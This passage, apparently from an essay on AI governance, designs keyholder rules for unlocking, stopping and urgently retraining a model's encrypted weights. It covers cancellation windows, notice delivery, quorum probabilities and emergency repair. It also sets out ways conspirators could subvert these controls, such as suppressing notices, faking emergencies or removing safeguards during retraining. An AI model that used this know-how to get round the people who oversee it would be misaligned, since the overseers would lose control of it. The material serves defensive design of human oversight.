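Theory confirms that cancellation works only if messages arrive in time. In *Asynchronous Authentication*, Mouallem and Eyal (2023) studied systems that try to tell a rightful user from an attacker when there is no limit on how long a message may take. They proved that exchanging messages with the user adds no security in this setting, because for any system that does so, some fixed rule about which keys a person must present succeeds at least as often. If an attacker can hold back a warning or a reply for longer than the 30 days, the right to cancel gives no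 protection.

Zhang and colleagues deal with this by issuing the challenge on the Bitcoin network, where an attacker can't easily suppress a message. To remove Alice from a shared wallet, the others publish a payment of 0.00001 bitcoin that Alice can spend at any time. A second payment, which moves the shared money out of Alice's control, works only if the first is still unspent after a delay. In their example, the delay is 144 blocks, or about a day. Alice can cancel the removal by spending the first payment.

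The design also does not rely on a protected device to keep time, because whoever runs the device can feed it a false date. If someone gives the device a false version of Bitcoin's records, the payments it signs are worthless on the real network.

This protection doesn't apply to weights. If someone tricks a module into releasing a key share, that share works everywhere and nobody can take it back. The fourth step therefore has three panel members check for objections and then confirm the date themselves before they enter their shares.

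A public ledger would still be useful for publishing the notice and recording objections, but seven named people can also receive the notice in person. The 30 days should begin only when each keyholder has signed a receipt, or when a process server (someone paid to deliver legal papers) has handed over the notice or established that the keyholder is dead or can't be found. An unanswered email should not count as silence. If the process server finds a keyholder in a police cell or an intensive care unit, the start of the 30 days should be delayed. A conspirator could abuse that rule to delay recovery, but not to get the weights.

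The developer should not choose the process server or run the mail system that carries the notices. *Interactive Multi-Credential Authentication* (Maram, Kelkar and Eyal, 2024) studies systems that notify a customer and allow time to abort, and recommends "sticky" messages for security notifications. A notice to a keyholder should stay visible until the keyholder answers it, even if an intruder with access to the inbox tries to delete it.

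A receipt proves that a message arrived, but not that the keyholder paid attention to it. Keyholders who are routinely tested every quarter may acknowledge a real recovery as automatically as the election trustees that Benaloh and colleagues describe. Some tests should therefore use a dummy key and simulate a recovery that a careful keyholder would object to. If only half of the keyholders object, the developer knows which row of the table applies, and should replace some keyholders before relying on the recovery path.

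### Stopping a model and starting one

Thirty days is far too long to wait in an emergency, but stopping a model doesn't require unlocking its weights, so the rules for stopping one can be much looser than the rules for starting one.

Suppose each keyholder has a 50% chance of answering within an hour at night. The chance of reaching at least five of seven is 23%, and the chance of reaching at least two is 94%. If any two keyholders can stop the model, the developer can almost always stop it within an hour.

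The chance that at least two of the seven keyholders are corrupt is 4.4%. That risk is far too high for unlocking the weights, but it is tolerable for a stop because the harm is an interruption. Letting any single keyholder order a stop would be less wise, since the chance that at least one is corrupt is 30%.

Two keyholders should still not be able to keep a model switched off indefinitely, because that would give them a veto, which normally requires three. The stop could lapse after three days unless a third keyholder supported it, and the rules could bar the same two from repeating it for a month. Once the stop lapsed, the developer could restart the version the keyholders had already approved.

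Even in an emergency, five keyholders should have to agree before anyone starts a new version, copies the weights or trains them further, because a mistake may be permanent.

### An urgent repair that needs the weights

The hardest case is a model that people depend on and that only further training can fix. Suppose a hospital network uses a model to check prescriptions, and researchers find that it recommends dangerous doses for a certain combination of drugs. The developer has to decrypt the weights to retrain the model and remove the fault.

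Before the repair, the developer can put a filter in front of the protected machines to catch requests that mention those drugs and send them to a pharmacist. It can also go back to the previous version if that version did not have the fault and is still on the approved list. Either step may make the repair less urgent, and neither gives anyone new access to the weights.

If the repair is still urgent, the developer has to reach five keyholders quickly. Suppose each has an 80% chance of being reachable within four hours. The chance of finding five is then 85%. There are two obvious ways to improve on this:

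| Arrangement | Chance of reaching a quorum in four hours | Chance that a corrupt group can unlock |
|---|---|---|
| Seven keyholders, each 80% reachable | 85% | 6 in a million |
| The same, each with a deputy who also holds a working share | 99.8% | 156 in a million |
| Seven keyholders paid to be on call, each 95% reachable | 99.6% | 6 in a million |

Giving deputies working copies of the shares makes misuse 26 times more likely, because a conspirator can approach either of two people for each share. Paying keyholders to be on call works almost as well as having these deputies and adds no risk. Deputies should receive a share only when they permanently take over a keyholder's seat.

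Approval may not be the slowest part of recovery. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues bans interactive coding on machines with direct access to the most capable models' weights, and requires all code to be tested and signed before it runs there. Retraining a model and checking that the fault has gone would usually take days, long enough to find five keyholders even without paying them to be on call.

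The keyholders can also limit what they approve. They could allow one training job, on named machines with tested software, and let the result leave those machines only in encrypted form. Releasing the repaired version to the hospitals would require testing and then a second approval. Then, if an insider used the emergency to remove the model's safeguards, no approved machine would run the altered model.

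On some nights, only four keyholders will still answer. The developer should then leave the repair undone and rely on the filter, the old version or the pharmacists. A faster path would also be open to anyone who could convincingly fake an emergency. And a hospital that can't manage for a day without the model is already in danger from an ordinary hardware failure.
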